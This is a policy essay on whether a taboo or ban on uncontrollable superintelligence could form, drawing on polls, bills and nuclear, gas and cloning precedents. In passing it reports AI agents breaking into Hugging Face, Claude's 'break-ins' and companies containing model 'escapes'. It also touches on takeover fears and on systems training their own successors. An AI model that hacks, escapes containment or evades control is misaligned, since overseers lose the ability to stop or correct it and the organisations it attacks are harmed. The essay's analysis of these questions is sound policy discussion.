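Polls suggest that many people would accept a ban. In a September 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent of Americans polled agreed that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 per cent of British respondents favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI. Both sponsors campaign for limits on AI. The wording also matters, since an AI smarter than humans is not necessarily uncontrollable. The Future of Life Institute's poll offered the option of waiting for proof of safety, and people who want that may not want a permanent ban.

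None of these questions asked people to give anything up. A better survey, modelled on Press, Sagan and Valentino's experiments on nuclear weapons, would tell some respondents that a superintelligence could probably cure most cancers, or that China was a year from finishing its own. If support for a ban fell sharply in those groups, opposition to superintelligence would look more like a preference than a taboo. Landes makes a similar point about the roughly 33 local measures restricting data centres that Americans voted for in November. Those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

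### Six conditions for a taboo

**A recognisable act.** Anyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a company training a superintelligence might look much like one training an ordinary model. Under the British definition, nobody could be sure that a developer had built a superintelligence until the system could already overpower the authorities. ControlAI's drafters therefore also prohibit some of the steps towards it, such as automating AI research. They list four skills as warnings: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A developer that materially improved one of these skills would be presumed to have run a substantial risk of building a superintelligence.

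OpenAI's agents had already shown the first of these skills when they broke into Hugging Face. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the American bill on similar grounds, arguing that AI already in use has the traits the bill's sponsors want to ban. Supporters can reasonably reply that a safe limit has to lie well below the danger, but people would then have to condemn systems much like those they use at work.

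A limit on computing power is easier to check but looks arbitrary. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, is above MIRI's limit and below the one in the American bills. But arbitrary limits can last. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a speaker in a House of Lords debate offering the Warnock committee as a model for superintelligence. In 1984 that committee proposed that British scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which nobody could yet do. The rule came under pressure after researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days in 2016, and in 2021 the main stem cell society relaxed its own version. Frontier developers, by contrast, passed 10²⁵ operations years ago, so a limit on computing power would require them to return to smaller training runs.

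Nuclear war has a shared image of horror in Hiroshima, but politicians discussing superintelligence still borrow images from fiction and from other weapons. In another Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, a peer mentioned the film *Ex Machina*, in which an AI does not let people pull the plug. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel has said that the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence could rival that of a nuclear strike. The source for Vice President Vance's remark about "building Frankenstein" is Miotti, who campaigns for a ban, so the remark is weak evidence that Vance shares the horror.

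The known victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly organisations, and harms such as stolen passwords are hard to photograph. A November cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, came closer to ordinary people's lives. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that AI tools "enabled" the attack but that the authorities had not yet determined who was behind it. If people used AI to carry it out, the attack supports a norm against misuse more than a norm against building uncontrollable systems.

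**Stigma in place of prestige.** Building superintelligence is still prestigious. Meta named its main AI group Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence. *Time* magazine named "the Architects of AI" its person of the year for 2025. The US counterpart to the UK's AI Security Institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Prestige can also drive governments, as Barnhart found in a study of the Space Race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) applies that study to the rivalry between the United States and China.

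Scientists can keep their prestige for some time even when people are horrified by the weapons they helped create. Fritz Haber, who directed Germany's first gas attack, received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1918 for his work on ammonia. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were heroes to many Americans in 1945, and a stigma against using it formed within about ten years. This precedent offers campaigners limited encouragement, because governments could accept that stigma while still honouring the bomb's builders, but a taboo on uncontrollable superintelligence has to make building it shameful.

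Miotti argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would threaten whoever built it as much as everyone else. If so, there is nothing to gain from building one. But no company intends to build an uncontrollable system. Companies expect to keep control, and other people think they are mistaken.

Suppose a developer would gain *G* from a superintelligence it could control, would lose *L* from one it could not, and thinks it will lose control with probability *p*. It will build the system if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is ten times the gain, the limit is about 9 per cent. A developer that puts the risk at 5 per cent will go ahead, and one that puts it at 20 per cent will not, although both are horrified by the same outcome. A developer that ignores other people's losses will also accept more risk. A norm against "uncontrollable"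 superintelligence would therefore restrain few developers unless somebody else decided whether a system was controllable.

Superintelligence is also expected to bring much larger benefits than blinding lasers or cloned babies. Miotti replies that other AI development could continue under a ban. Armies gave up gas partly because they had conventional weapons, and specialised AI for medicine or engineering might be a similar substitute for superintelligence. Nobody yet knows how many of the hoped-for benefits these systems could deliver.

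A profession can help enforce a taboo by excluding violators. Biologists denounced He Jiankui within days, but AI researchers have no comparable habit. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. He and many colleagues who share his fear still work for frontier AI companies, and the profession has not excluded them for it.

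Exclusion would also matter less if anyone could obtain a powerful model. Phillips reports that on 1 December Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that users can download and modify. A researcher whom the leading companies refused to hire could still work on such a model, but probably couldn't train its successor without a great many chips.

The United States and China are critical states for such a taboo, and neither supports prohibition. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out requiring companies to get a licence before they release new models, according to The Standard. The Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Dario Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering", but President Xi Jinping has said that AI will always remain under human control, according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). Campaigners in China could graft a ban on uncontrollable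 systems onto Xi's statement, although his government interprets control in its own way.

The United States and China would both have to join a ban. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only six months. They thought that if both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

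Britain has come closest to the language of prohibition without adopting it. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and that humans must always keep control of AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027 and lists his four safeguards: human control, openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and AI that benefits the public. These do not include a ban, but the principle of human control, taken literally, already rules out a superintelligence that its makers could not stop.

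### Whether stigma could work in time

Supporters of a taboo can argue that stigma spreads faster than treaties. A graduate can refuse a job, and an investor can refuse to buy shares, before governments agree on anything. He Jiankui, for example, lost his standing more than a year before a court convicted him. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that a moral backlash could slow AI sooner than regulation.

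Developers' own fears help this argument. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that their products killed people, whereas some of the people building frontier models say openly that theirs might. Politicians who distrust activists can cite Hubinger instead. But when people see a thoughtful person like him hold that belief and carry on working, they may conclude that the danger is exaggerated or that the work is respectable despite it.

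The hardest objection for supporters of a taboo is that people may never get a chance to learn from a violation. The taboos on gas and nuclear weapons took hold only after those weapons had killed people, but the first uncontrollable superintelligence might kill everyone. The norm would therefore have to work before its first serious breach. The norms against human cloning and blinding lasers did, but few people wanted what those norms prohibited.

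People might learn the same lesson from smaller incidents, with less harm. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training because of the attack on Hugging Face. But people can also take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. A company that has contained several escapes may feel safer than one that has had none, although the next system may be harder to contain.

Secrecy is another problem. A government that thought superintelligence would let it dominate others might hide its project, as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons. Scher and colleagues answer that frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which intelligence agencies can trace through a supply chain with few manufacturers. Inspectors would then monitor how the owners used the chips.

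This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, then after about two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what once took 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into algorithms, which is harder to detect because a few people can do it with notes and small experiments. They propose interviews and whistleblower protections. Stigma could help, since people are more likely to report a colleague if they find the work shameful.

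Others doubt that any norm could overcome the incentives. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and finds that coordination is harder for AI, partly because it has civilian as well as military uses and breaches are hard to verify. He cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks about such weapons.

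Drones are a poor test of a norm against uncontrollable AI, because an army that uses more drones does not expect them to destroy its own country. Dasdan's model also assumes a prisoner's dilemma, which governments would not face if they expected to lose control of any superintelligence they built. But his comparison shows how much would have to change if governments do not expect to lose control.

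### Whether pacing helps or replaces prohibition

Company leaders who call for "pacing" want AI to advance more slowly but do not want to abandon superintelligence. According to Phillips, Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated, so a company could delay that long without expecting China to overtake it.

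The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under their proposal, developers could build superintelligence in stages but would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

Advocates of prohibition think slowing down is not enough. In Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, Sanders says that people racing towards a cliff should brake and not merely "ease up on the gas pedal". Miotti argues that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. He is right if companies simply build the same system later. But a delay could reduce the risk if researchers used it to learn how to control such systems, as Amodei hopes.

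The Warnock committee is an awkward precedent for both sides. Members of the Lords cite its 14-day rule as a prohibition, but the committee also recommended letting scientists experiment on embryos under licence before that limit. Parliament agreed in 1990, and a practice that many Britons had found repugnant became respectable. Licences for frontier models could likewise make the pursuit of superintelligence respectable.

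Partial limits have also led to abolition. British campaigners against slavery attacked the slave trade first. Parliament ended the trade in 1807 but did not vote to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, and in the years between, the campaigners argued that slavery was wrong in itself. Pacing is more likely to lead to a taboo if its advocates likewise say that there are systems nobody should build, rather than mostly saying, as Amodei and Altman do, that nobody should build them yet.

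Pacing could still create some of what a prohibition would need, such as inspectors inside companies and thresholds at which work must stop. It would also shift the burden of proof to developers. If they never managed to show that they could control a system, pacing would become prohibition in practice. Much would depend on what happened when a valuable model reached a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety policies, so a threshold that a company can change on its own would be weak protection.

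### Whether stigma would drive cautious people away

Some people who worry about superintelligence oppose stigmatising those who build it because they fear the most conscientious would leave first. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 are cautious. If stigma persuades 150 of the cautious researchers and 70 of the others to leave, 780 remain and the cautious share falls from 30 per cent to about 19. With fewer people, the work would slow down, but the remaining group would be more willing to take risks. Whether the world would be safer would depend on which effect was larger.

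The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. His departure did not delay the American bomb, but he spent the next half-century campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have had a more immediate influence on legislators than Rotblat's departure did. People who leave cannot fix a model's safeguards, but they can tell outsiders what they saw and show that someone in their position could refuse.

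Stigma could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. If disclosing Claude's break-ins had brought disgrace on everyone at Anthropic, its managers would have had more reason to keep quiet. Regulators would then lose evidence they need, unless the law punished concealment more heavily than the incident.

Campaigners can reduce both risks by condemning particular acts rather than the whole occupation. Biologists denounced He Jiankui without turning against genetics, which was easier because he had crossed a clear line. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be letting a system design and train its successor without human approval at each stage, an act ControlAI's draft already singles out. Researchers who refused to do that could stay in the field and keep their colleagues' respect.

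### What the nuclear analogy can and cannot support

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful across the economy, that software is harder to detect than a reactor, and that private companies build it. Experts also disagree about AI's dangers, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy can still be useful as a source of concepts, as a warning about policies that failed, and as a way to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

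She groups the works under the early development of technologies, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules, with no separate category for how taboos form. The omission matters because the nuclear taboo restrains governments from using weapons they already have, but an uncontrollable superintelligence might do its damage without anybody deciding to use it. A norm that began only after it was built would therefore come too late.

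A closer parallel predates the atomic bomb. Hatz describes Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried from the 1930s to persuade colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Like campaigners now, he wanted scientists to restrain themselves while the danger was still theoretical. Grace found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though he probably made physicists more aware of how others might apply their work.

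Countries may reject controls that they think preserve a rival's lead. After 1945, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which countries would have handed dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses. MIRI's draft avoids this problem between the United States and China by giving both a place on its governing council, but other countries could see it as an attempt by the two leaders to keep them from catching up. India made a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and never signed it.

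The analogy better shows that official attitudes can change. In 1946 the great powers seriously discussed international control of a technology that had just won a war, but rivalry had ended that openness by the early 1950s. If another serious incident makes governments receptive to a ban on uncontrollable superintelligence, they may not stay receptive for long. This is the practical argument for drafting treaties before anyone is ready to sign them.

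### Signs that a taboo is forming or failing

When a norm is working, people who breach it try to justify or conceal what they did, and others react to the breach. The same signs would suggest that a norm against building uncontrollable superintelligence was working.

| Mark | A taboo may be forming if | It may be failing if | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Developers insist that their systems are not superintelligent, or plead exceptional circumstances | They openly pursue superintelligence and cite profits, cures or China | Leading companies and the White House use the word with pride |
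| Concealment | Developers deny such projects to their own staff, allies and the public | They advertise the goal to recruits and investors | Companies keep methods from rivals but publicise the goal |
| Reactions to a breach | Investors, colleagues and friendly governments cut ties with the violator | Only rivals and victims object | Legislators and some employees protested about the summer's incidents, and developers resumed work after pauses |

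A company might drop the word "superintelligence" and keep trying to build it. That would show that its managers expected disapproval, but not that they had accepted the norm. One would have to check whether they also stopped automating research or cut spending on larger training runs. A company that pauses because its newest model is unreliable may only be protecting its customers. A better sign of acceptance would be a company abandoning a model it could have sold, on the grounds that nobody should build such a thing, even though a rival was close behind.

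Politicians' actions will also be evidence of whether a taboo is forming. In the United States, the test is whether Republicans sponsor the next version of the ban, since a taboo needs support from both parties. At the Manchester summit, governments could name a kind of system that nobody may build, or they could again endorse human control without deciding what it rules out. China's reaction to an American breach would be weak evidence, because Beijing would have reason to protest anyway. It would be much stronger evidence if Britain publicly condemned an American company for coming too close to uncontrollable superintelligence, even though this strained its alliance with Washington.
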